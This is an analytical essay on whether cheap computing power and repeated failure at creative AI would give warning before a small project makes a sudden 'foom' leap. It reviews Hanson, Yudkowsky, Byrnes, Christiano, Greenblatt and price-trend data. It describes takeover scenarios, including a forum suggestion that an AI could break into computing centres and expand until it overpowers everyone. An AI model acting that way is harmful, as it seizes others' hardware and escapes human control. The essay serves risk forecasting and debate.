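# Warning Signs Before a Sudden, Affordable Leap in AI

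## What the argument claims

Many organisations have so far advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at about the same pace, with the best systems only a little ahead of the next best. Some researchers fear that one project, with a budget that is modest by world standards, could make a *leap*, a sudden rise in AI ability that takes its system from unremarkable to far ahead of the rest of the world combined. The leap is *affordable* if the project can pay to train and run the system without controlling a large share of the world's computing power.

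One reply to the fear of a sudden, affordable leap in AI is that two visible signs would come first. Computing power would become cheap enough for an ordinary project to buy, and for some time afterwards AI systems would still fail to think creatively, however much computing power their builders used. If this is right, governments and researchers can hold back their main effort until both signs appear. If not, they have to prepare now without knowing when the leap will come.

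### The scenario

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks a leap is unlikely but has described it in more detail than many people who fear it. The scenario in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) starts with a small team and its one AI system, both tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture (the way its parts fit together), and performance rises sharply. The better system soon helps the team find several related innovations, which raise performance again. Other teams improve much less over the same period. Once the team has applied all its innovations, its system beats the entire rest of the world at one or more key tasks.

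Hanson names two tasks, either of which would let the project gather resources until it was in effect more powerful than the whole world economy, within hours to months. One is theft, which means taking resources from others and stopping them from taking them back. The other is innovation, which here means making the system better at a wide range of mental work with the same resources. He also allows for a version without a big new idea, in which the system passes a size threshold and can then do far more than its size would suggest.

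"Foom" is the nickname for such a takeoff. The idea's best-known defender is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes him defining "fast" as weeks or hours and the resulting system as "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades.

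Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) shows the leap as a curve, which Hanson describes in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), reprinted with other Hanson posts in Arjun Panickssery's collection *Our Future*. The system's ability first passes that of one representative adult with today's tools. It then reaches the "crossover", where its own work becomes the main source of its further improvement, and later matches the combined ability of all humanity. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries, and he thought a fast or moderate one more likely. Hanson noticed that the lines for a single human and for humanity are flat, and he asked why everyone else's tools would barely improve while the project's system improved so much.

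### A leap, fast progress and slow progress

People often use one name for three different futures. In the slow one, machines take over human work at about the pace of the past century, and each generation has time to adjust.

In the fast but continuous scenario, firms and countries speed up more or less together. Hanson expects something like this. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), also in *Our Future*, he notes that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years and supposes that an economy dominated by AI might double every few months, after a transition of roughly a decade. Life would change at a bewildering rate, but courts, competitors and governments would still be dealing with parties of similar strength.

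A leap concerns the gap between one project and the rest, whatever the overall pace of progress. Hanson therefore argues that believing in a leap takes more than believing that machines will become much smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that a world of smart machines will grow much faster than ours. One must also believe that a team that starts small can outpace all the others combined, including AI teams with similar tools.

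For measuring sudden progress there is a fairly exact definition. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology in order to forecast AI, treats a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level that past progress would lead one to expect. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement:

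size in years = improvement from the advance ÷ average yearly improvement before it

If a score had been rising by 40 points a year and one new system added 200 points, the discontinuity would be five years. The group gives an example from chess, where a long-running record of the strength of chess programs shows a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress at the previous rate.

Under this definition, the size of a leap depends on a judgment about how to extend the old trend. The formula also breaks down when a measure starts from zero, since the first roller coaster represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of roller coasters. AI Impacts therefore deals with first appearances separately. It adds that a new technology that really mattered would also move some broader measure that people were already tracking, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

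A discontinuity can happen without a leap, as with the chess program of 2007, which did not lead to a takeover. A leap could also happen without a discontinuity in the strict sense, if AI that improves AI makes each step only slightly quicker than the one before. AI Impacts accepts that such a feedback loop, if it sped up enough, would look much like a discontinuity to the people living through it. But the group thinks that one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere.

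### The argument in steps

The argument for two warning signs concerns affordable leaps only. Set out in order, it runs:

1. A project with ordinary means can make a leap only if it can buy the computing power that its system needs.
2. If one such project can buy that much computing power, so can many others. None of them has yet built the system, so they must lack something else: an idea or method that nobody has found, a *missing insight*.
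3. Shortly before an affordable leap, then, two conditions hold together: ample computing power and a missing insight.
4. Both conditions last for some time, because computing power gets cheaper gradually and an important discovery can take years to arrive.
5. Outsiders can observe both. They can follow the price and quantity of computer chips, and they can watch well-equipped projects try, and fail, to build systems that think creatively.
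6. So the world should see affordable computing power together with repeated failure to get creative thinking, for some time before an affordable leap.

*Hardware overhang* is existing computing power that a better method could suddenly put to much greater use. It makes the leap cheap, because the project that finds the insight does not have to wait for anyone to build more machines.

Creative thinking is the ability to watch for, because the project in Hanson's scenario wins by innovating faster than everybody else. A system that can only repeat or recombine what people have taught it cannot do that, however fast it works. This reasoning fits the theft version less well, since a system might conceivably steal very well without being inventive in any deep sense.

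If the steps of the argument are sound, an affordable leap cannot come without the signs, so a year without them is safe from this particular danger. The signs can appear without a leap, though. For example, the missing insight might turn out to be fifty small insights that different teams find and share over twenty years. Progress would then be fast or slow, but no project would pull away from the others.

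Two of the steps are the most likely to be wrong. Going from "nobody has built it" to "an idea is missing" assumes that the idea is the only thing left. A shortage of suitable training data or plain engineering difficulty could also hold every project back, and neither needs a flash of insight to fix. Hanson's threshold version is a harder case, because if size alone produces the leap, no insight was ever missing. The claim that the conditions last is weaker still. If computing power became sufficient in March and somebody had the idea in June, both signs would strictly speaking have been present, but no one could have recognized them in time.

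Secrecy does less harm to the failure sign than one might expect. If a project finds the insight and hides it, every other project keeps failing, so the sign looks the same from outside. It is still correct, but observers cannot tell that it will disappear within months.

### Where the argument comes from

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about sudden takeoffs in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller, and the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

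The collection opens with a post of 12 November 2008 in which Hanson invents a company called UberTool. It plans to have a set of tools improve one another in a closed process until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. His real example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could become tools for improving tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before the rest of the world used them. But the team never took over any industry, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and his people dispersed. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

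Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list of factors that affect whether one competitor can beat the others by a wide margin, such as how much quality depends on a few crucial design choices and how easily information leaks to rivals. He added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity, together with the way earlier wins help a competitor win again, explained why human brains took over the planet and Engelbart did not. He also thought AI that rewrites itself would have far more recursivity than any team of people with good tools.

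The disagreement is largely about *lumpiness*, the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps instead of many small ones. The missing-insight part of the argument depends on the last step to powerful AI being one big insight. If the last step is instead thousands of small improvements, as Hanson thinks the history of innovation suggests, there is no single gap for anyone to close suddenly.

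The two-sign argument has no clear author. The posts on AI in *Our Future*, which run from 2008 to 2023, contain parts of the argument but not all of it. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson compares the fear of a sudden theory of intelligence to the fear of a sudden theory of "betterness", and says that people would want clearer indications that such a theory even exists before taking the fear especially seriously. He is asking for evidence beforehand, but does not say what it would look like. In the 2014 post on Bostrom, he writes that hardware advances seem to drive most software innovation, because good ideas are available but usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough.

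This last remark fits poorly with the two signs. On the two-sign view, cheap computing power arrives first and the idea comes later. Hanson thinks the idea usually exists already and the hardware comes late, so a long period of cheap computing power without creative thinking should be rare. If he is right about the order, the two signs may never appear together, because affordable leaps would not happen either. Anyone who observed both signs for several years would have some evidence against his view, and so some reason to take leaps more seriously than he does.

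### Whether preparation can wait

Hanson does generally think that problems would become visible early enough to act on. In September 2019 he talked to AI Impacts about whether people should already be putting significant effort into reducing risks from advanced AI. According to the interviewers' summary in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expects "concrete signatures of problems before it's too late" and doubts that people must coordinate big things far ahead.

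Hanson's reasons for waiting are economic, since people will know more later and resources saved now can grow in the meantime. He also argues that useful work on a problem usually starts from concrete designs. To illustrate this, he asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022) makes the same point with cars and international courts. In 2019 he also thought that human-level AI was at least a century away, an estimate from before large language models came into wide use. The case for waiting depends on warnings that come early enough to act on, but not strictly on that estimate.

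Hanson did not, however, promise any warning of a leap. In an exchange about the LessWrong post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, he wrote that the foom scenario "has few visible indications of a problem looming" and so forces people to work far ahead of time. He thought waiting made sense in the scenarios that do come with warning. He told AI Impacts much the same, that if powerful AI appears suddenly in one place and nobody can influence it afterwards, people can only act beforehand. The two-sign argument therefore goes further than Hanson by extending the promise of warning to a leap.

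Simple arithmetic, which AI Impacts recorded him doing aloud, shows the difference. If powerful AI is on average two centuries away and will arrive all at once without warning, the chance of it arriving in any given year is about 1 in 200. He called that half a percent "pretty high", high enough that one had better do something now. Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that both warning signs are present in one year out of ten and that leaps happen only in those years. The average chance is the same, but it is zero in nine years out of ten and 5 percent in the other. Somebody who trusted the signs could do little in the years without both signs and a great deal in the years with them.

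*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* says its "huge crux" is how quickly a system could get beyond human control. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more broadly that fast AI progress would leave no time for slow trial and error, so some challenges will go badly unless people prepare in advance. Both allow that there may be warning signs, but they dispute the assumption that people could do enough after seeing them.

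In the LessWrong exchange about that assumption, Hanson argued that solving problems depends mostly on the total resources people devote to them, and much less on time. The post's writer replied that the safest approaches to AI seem to require solving hard philosophical problems, possibly a century's work, and that starting at a clear ten-year warning would be pretty hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected useful work once the actual form of the systems was known. Another participant argued that even if Hanson is right about everything else, today's money should go to preparing for a leap without warning if that is as likely as a gradual arrival with warning, because the gradual case will attract plenty of money when its signs appear.

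One participant offered a rough formula from software development: output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. Taken literally, this means that work that takes ten programmers thirty years would take a thousand programmers ten years, so a hundredfold increase in staff saves only two thirds of the time. A reply pointed to an exception, where the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make. In that case, a hundred independent teams have roughly a hundred times the chance of one team, and money that arrives late would do much more good.

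## How a cheap leap could happen

A cheap leap depends on a single breakthrough within reach of a small team. In this scenario, chips get cheaper for years while every known way of building AI uses them poorly. Then one team finds a better way, and it can use the idea at once because the cheap hardware already exists (the hardware overhang). In a single training run (the long computation in which an AI system learns), its system gains abilities that other teams could not get with far more hardware.

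*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this picture with a gradual one. In the gradual version, early AI speeds up AI research a little, later AI speeds it up more, and near-human systems eventually do most of the research. In the sudden version, "some single key insight" turns pattern matchers into "true intelligence", and AI goes from far below human level to human level or higher as soon as somebody has the insight. The date of the insight then matters a great deal, because it determines how much hardware there is to exploit.

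### An example with invented numbers

Researchers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The counts are so large that people write them in the form 1e24, which means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The round numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the best known method needs 1e26 FLOP to train a system that can think creatively, and a project can afford only 1e24, a hundredth of what it needs. If somebody on its staff then finds a method that needs only 1e23, the project can do ten full runs on the same budget, so it can still succeed if nine of them fail.

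The later the insight comes, the larger the effect. If the price of computing power halves every two years, it halves five times in ten years, so the same budget buys 32 times as much.

| | Insight today | Insight in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| What the budget buys | 1e24 FLOP | 3.2e25 FLOP |
| Full runs with the old method | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Full runs with the new method | 10 | 320 |
| Copies the same hardware can run | about 116 | about 3,700 |

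The last row is there because chips that have finished training a system are free to run it. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so hardware that gets through 1e24 FLOP in that time performs about 1.2e17 FLOP a second. If one copy working at human speed needs 1e15 FLOP a second, the hardware can run about 116 of them:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (training time in seconds × FLOP per second for one copy)

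The copies can work day and night. In a week, 116 of them work as many hours as nearly 500 people with 40-hour jobs, and 3,700 of them work as many hours as 15,000 such people.

The example so far leaves out richer projects. A company with a hundred times the budget could already have trained the system by the old method, and one with ten times the budget could do so once prices fell tenfold, which takes a little under seven years. So a small project can surprise everyone only if the old method costs more than the richest project can pay, or if it fails at any price. If the old method works but is too expensive, falling prices will eventually let somebody build the system without the insight. If it fails at any price, the hardware overhang keeps growing until somebody has the idea.

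A workforce of 3,700 copies, the size of a large company, would not outmatch the world economy unless the copies were far better than people or got hold of much more hardware. A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion among people working on AI safety, described one way an AI could get more hardware. It breaks into somebody else's computing centre, expands into it, and uses its increased ability to break into better defended ones, until it can take on everybody else. Other participants doubted this because slightly weaker AI systems might already have exploited the easy targets, and the owners of the first centre might notice and shut it down before the AI reached a second.

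The insight also has to stay inside the project. If it leaks, a company with a hundred times the hardware can run a hundred times as many copies as the inventors.

### The human brain as evidence

Steven Byrnes makes an unusually complete case for a cheap leap in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's AI lacks. Today's main *paradigm*, or basic way of building AI, is the large language model (LLM), which gets most of its ability by learning to imitate human writing. Byrnes expects a different paradigm, which he calls brain-like AGI, to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

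Byrnes's evidence that such a paradigm exists is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with around six characteristic layers each. He regards the cortex as one more or less uniform learning method that starts from random settings. For readers who doubt this, he offers a broader argument. The design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit into the rather small human genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with no change to this design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

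Nobody knows how the cortex produces intelligence. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about its layers. Byrnes points out that anyone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a simulation that reasons, founds companies and does science. Decades of work and billions of dollars have produced only toy simulations. The cortex's method is one of the clearest candidates anyone has offered for a missing insight, because people can be sure it exists.

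The method would also be very general. A person can get better at piloting a new kind of remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes expects one AI design to learn industrial design or robotics in the same way. If he is right, the copies in the example above could move into any line of work.

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would surely have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rather rarely appear suddenly when people could have had them many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases are weak support, since nobody was spending billions on improving them. His comparison with mathematics is better. Nobody has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers,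 despite a long-standing million-dollar prize, yet the proof may turn out to be short and elegant.

Some readers of the essay thought the missing insight had already been found. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has worked out many of the secrets of the cortex. The commenter added that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, match it without substantially beating it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the designs might share a limit that comes from the whole approach. AI Impacts had already reasoned in general terms that if nobody has the key algorithm yet, finding it could produce a discontinuity. It also reasoned that if people already have the algorithm, the remaining work is probably to gather enough hardware, which one would ordinarily expect to happen gradually.

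The brain is proof that matter can learn this way, but it is much weaker evidence of how people will discover the method, and no evidence of whether they will do so in one step.

### One graphics card and thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that training and running AI at human level and human speed will take about one consumer gaming graphics card. By his estimate, training will need 1,000 times less computing power than developers were using to train LLMs in 2022. His reference point is OpenAI's GPT-4, at 2e25 FLOP, so the new method would need about 2e22. The project in the invented example could pay for fifty such runs.

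Byrnes expects researchers to use more than a single gaming card. With ten or so H100s (Nvidia's data-centre chips), he thinks they could take a system from random settings to the level of a human adult in perhaps a couple of weeks. A run of 2e22 FLOP in two weeks requires about 1.7e16 FLOP a second, and the same hardware could then run about 17 copies at the invented rate of 1e15 FLOP a second each. That is a tiny workforce, but Byrnes expects the world's existing chips to be enough for hundreds of millions of AI systems at human level and speed. He also expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known.

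He asserts the figure of one graphics card without arguing for it in the essay, writing "I won't defend that here" and referring readers to his earlier piece on hardware. He does observe that different learning methods have different curves of performance against computing power. The curves for transformers and an older type of network differ, so the curve for a new paradigm could differ from both. This is a good reason not to rule out cheap training on the basis of LLM costs, but it gives no reason to expect training to be cheap. He also declines to argue for his belief that LLMs will never become superintelligent, and says that people will find out soon enough.

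One commenter argued that graphics cards are poorly suited to imitating the brain. In this view, the brain's advantage lies in its huge number of connections, many of them long-distance, and a chip that does arithmetic very fast still moves signals between distant parts too slowly to imitate it. The commenter quoted a figure of 5,000 modern graphics chips to match one brain by this measure, but the figure came from a chatbot and the commenter had not checked it. The general point does not depend on that figure. A FLOP count can make a brain-like method look cheaper to run on existing chips than it is.

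Byrnes argues at much greater length for his estimate of research effort. He thinks it may take only 0 to 30 person-years to get the new paradigm from seeming irrelevant to reaching superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* estimates that LLM developers will need millions of person-years to make the same progress.

Byrnes's main reason is that LLMs gain useful abilities quickly by imitating human text, though imitation naturally limits them to what people already know, while a brain-like system has to work its way up to human understanding without that head start. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little extra work to go far beyond it. Any obstacle to superintelligence that Byrnes can think of would also have stopped the system earlier,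 before it could do intellectual work that LLMs cannot. Nearly all the difficulty therefore comes while outsiders see nothing remarkable.

Once a system passed human level, developers would have obvious ways to improve it. They could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or let copies merge what they had learned. Byrnes estimates that going from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence would take zero to two years of calendar time. In the zero case, a single training run would take the system the whole way.

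To explain how this could happen without AI that improves itself, he uses a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Forecasters who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, and that optimization power rises even faster as AI joins the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low after the paradigm changes, so an ordinary research team would be enough to make rapid progress. In Hanson's scenario the system helps its makers find the next innovations, but in Byrnes's that help comes late and only shortens an already short period.

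### Many copies of something slightly better

Much of the example's force comes from the ability to copy AI systems, and AI Impacts thinks this force is mostly an illusion. The group considered two arguments. The simple one is that developers with one advanced system can make a huge number at little extra cost. The more detailed one is about computing power, which developers use to search for a good design, to train systems of that design, and to run them. Searching seems to need much more computing power than training, and training much more than running, so when the search succeeds, there must already be enough hardware to run vast numbers of the trained system.

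AI Impacts answers that almost every product takes much less effort to reproduce than to develop, so if this caused jumps, they would be everywhere, especially in software. Usually there are none, because the new product replaces many copies of something slightly worse. Developers can copy an improved audio player to many computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good, and people adopt it gradually because they already have one. Similarly, 116 copies of a new AI system would matter little if the same chips had been running 116 copies of a system 5 percent worse the month before.

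The group allows for an exception if human-level software had appeared when it wrote its analysis. Such software would have been far better than anything computers were then doing, and might have spread quickly to a lot of hardware. But the discovery itself would already have been a discontinuity, and copying would only have amplified it.

This seems right, and it makes the argument depend entirely on the insight. If a single step brings a thousandfold improvement, the chips have nothing comparable to replace, so the number of copies matters very much. AI Impacts doubts that such steps are likely, even when the idea behind them is simple. People have invented many simple things, but large discontinuities are rare across technologies, so anyone who expects one here needs a strong reason to think that intelligence is a particularly simple invention. Byrnes's argument from the genome is an attempt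 to provide one. AI Impacts also notes that evolution produced intelligence relatively quickly, but adds that evolution was not optimizing for the things people are good at.

### The slightly worse system that comes first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the best-known objection to sudden leaps in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is generally easier to work out than the thing itself, so when many groups are trying, somebody will build the slightly worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better version would. A project that then finished the better version would face rivals nearly as strong as itself.

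Christiano does not dispute that superintelligence would change everything quickly. In the passage that opens his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he places the main disagreement in the period before superintelligence arrives. People associate his view with the prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Participants in the 2019 open thread discussed whether his objection works against hardware overhang. One proposed that any AI that reached a high level by exploiting an overhang would follow a slightly earlier one that used the same hardware a little less well, because its algorithms or training data were somewhat worse. Somebody replied that if the earlier system came before the insight needed to use the hardware well, it could not exploit the overhang, and if it came after, it would already have the sudden advantage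 over everything older and so would itself be the leap that the objection was supposed to exclude.

The reply is valid if the whole insight comes at once. Suppose instead that the thousandfold gain in the invented example comes in three parts, each worth a factor of ten. The ability takes 1e25 FLOP after the first part, 1e24 after the second, and 1e23 after the third. A company that can afford 1e25 FLOP gets its system after the first discovery, while the small project has to wait for the second. If that takes two more years, the company has had that time to use its system, improve it and defend itself. The overhang is still there, but the richest project benefits first. To leap ahead, the small project would have to find all the parts itself in quick succession and keep them secret.

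Some people argue that developers should always use a sizable share of the world's computing power to run the smartest AI, so that no single breakthrough could suddenly set thousands of very fast systems to work. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, calls this "a pretty bad argument", partly because intelligence probably has threshold effects. Its example is the change from chimpanzees to humans, which was gradual in biological terms. AI Impacts draws a different lesson from this example, because evolution was selecting for survival and social success, and hardly at all for science or engineering. A builder aiming for human-like success from the start could probably have made creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans and only somewhat less capable.

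Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applied Christiano's objection to the case of brain-like AI in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects people to have a weaker version of the new paradigm first and run it at massive scale to make up for its inefficiency. In his view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster would have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

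Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would give them useful results earlier and at a lower level of capability. Byrnes thinks this would do harm. He imagines a woman with a brain module that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say whenever the same context comes up. If Bob says something she can't understand, she would learn more by asking what he means than by repeating it. Greenblatt answered that LLMs do more than repeat, since training on random computer code makes them better in many other contexts. He added that people also learn from imitation and would probably benefit from much more of it. This part of the dispute is about engineering, and experiments with hybrid systems could settle some of it before any leap.

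### What would slow it down

Byrnes has a general answer to people who expect gradual progress. They can argue that developers will use any one ingredient, such as speed or scale, early on to compensate for weaknesses elsewhere, so that it cannot cause a jump at the end, but this argument cannot hold for every ingredient. Gradual progress requires an obstacle that lets the new paradigm do impressive things that clearly point towards AGI, yet still keeps it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes says he cannot see what this obstacle could be. If developers did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become much easier to use once people understood the brain in outline.

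One obstacle, according to Greenblatt, is that the first versions of the new method might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human lifetime of learning takes. Removing that inefficiency would take a while, and meanwhile developers would be limited by how fast they could gather hardware or how fast factories could make it. He also does not think a simple core helps much, because a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet getting from that core to today's systems took many years of research.

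In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that people exaggerate this long tail of improvements, and that to the extent it exists, it comes from LLMs' dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI would not share. This reply relies on his own claim that brain-like AI will be cheap to train.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might involve something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to find, and that developers with only a few of them might get AI that was extremely expensive or only as capable as an unskilled worker. The commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small changes and keeps what is useful, so each of the 20 parts must have been useful when it appeared. A third participant was not convinced and gave the steam engine as a counterexample. Engineers developed it step by step from cruder machines, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece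 might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. Researchers who reverse-engineer the brain are like the person copying the engine. Byrnes agreed that there might be many essential parts. He claims only that a system without them would not impress anyone, so few person-years of work would remain once a system did.

Go provides some evidence on how quickly a system can pass through the human range. According to Greenblatt, a version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rose from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. That took less than three times as much computing power. He warned that such figures can make progress look faster than it is. His own estimate was that it would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power to get from a skilled player, two standard deviations above the median,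 to a strongly superhuman one at 7.5. (The standard deviation measures how widely people differ. Someone two above the median is in roughly the top 2 or 3 percent.)

In the invented example, suppose the new method makes a system as good as a skilled human for 1e23 FLOP. The project that finds it today can put its whole budget into a run ten times that size, which is too small for the climb that Greenblatt estimates. In ten years it could afford a run 320 times the size of the 1e23 FLOP run, which is just enough. So a long overhang may let a small project get past human level, while a short one would leave it at that level, where richer projects could soon overtake it.

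The result depends heavily on how much AI improves with each tenfold increase in computing power. For AI that matches top humans, Greenblatt expected a gain closer to 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take almost 40,000 times as much computing power, which neither version of the project could afford. Byrnes would reply that a new paradigm has its own curve relating computing power to capability, which nobody can measure before the paradigm exists.

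Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to a leap close to the one Byrnes has in mind, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He said he might go a little higher out of deference to people who find it more likely. He thought big jumps in general were more likely. He gave about a 10 percent chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20 percent to one at any time before extreme superintelligence. He equated two years of progress with a roughly 400-fold gain in effective computing power, so the thousandfold insight in the example would be worth about 2.3 years.

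## Affordable computing power as a warning sign

Nobody can know in advance how much computing power an affordable leap would take, because the method that would use it does not exist yet. Observers have to track measures of affordability instead. There are at least four, and in 2026 they conflict: the price of a FLOP, the price of a fixed level of AI ability, the share of the world's computing power that the largest projects use, and the time outsiders take to match the most capable systems of the day.

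### The price of a FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew by about 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent. The researchers used quarterly sales of 24 chips and divided the total rated speed of the chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation.

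Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have shown the price of a FLOP barely falling. An earlier Epoch AI study, which covered graphics chips over a longer period, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The invented example of a hardware overhang, in which the price halved every two years, lies between the two estimates. At 49 percent growth a year, a fixed budget buys about 54 times as much computing power after ten years, compared with 32 times in the example.

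These figures use the purchase price of chips and the speed listed on their specification sheets. Real programs run slower, and a buyer must also pay for servers, buildings and electricity. For the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch uses the price they pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be to an outsider.

### The price of a fixed ability

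The price of a given level of AI ability falls much faster than the price of a FLOP, because better software and better chips both lower it. Companies sell access to LLMs by the *token*, a word or piece of a word. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a million tokens cost $37.50, and the model scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In December 2024 a much smaller model, Phi 4, scored 53 percent at $0.12 per million tokens.

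Epoch AI tracked how the price of reaching a given level of performance changed on six benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other levels of performance, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest falls were the most recent, and Epoch warned that they might not last.

Price per token can mislead, because some newer models reason at length and use many more tokens on each question. In *The plunging price of thought*, Epoch's newest study of the subject, Roodman (2026) measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond.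 In January 2025 a new OpenAI model could reach it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model reached it for about a 750th of that, a fall of more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

The fall in prices may also be slowing. *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, says that the quarterly decline in Epoch's data slowed from 66 percent to 32 percent over two years. That is a change from about a 75-fold decline per year to a little under fivefold. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that Epoch tracked costs only from 2023, and that its figures for earlier years are extrapolations.

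*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reported slower declines. It used data from Epoch and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year because those models were bigger and did more reasoning.

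*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest decline, using the kind of price index that statisticians build for computers. Zhu estimated the ability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores and matched the results to 21,024 posted prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 percent a year, with an uncertainty interval of 10 to 59 percent. February and September 2025 account for half of the total change, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

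Zhu also looked at the price per completed task, which is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens a model uses to do the task. The data are too limited to establish any fall in this price or to refute Epoch's thirteenfold figure. Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data.

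Much of the gap between a 40 percent fall and a thirteenfold one comes from what each study tracks. Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Epoch looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. Epoch's approach is closer to what "affordable" means here, because a small project with a tight budget would also look for the cheapest way. But it is more exposed to a problem Zhu documents, which is that newer models may have seen benchmark questions in training. Zhu's index uses ten benchmarks to place older and newer models on one scale, and six of the nine that Zhu could check show signs of this problem. Leaving those six out hardly changes the ranking of models, but in one version of the index it cuts the yearly rate of decline by 0.40 on a logarithmic scale, where the main estimate is 0.51. A cheap model that has memorised the questions looks more capable than it is, which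 could exaggerate the fall in any series that uses benchmark scores.

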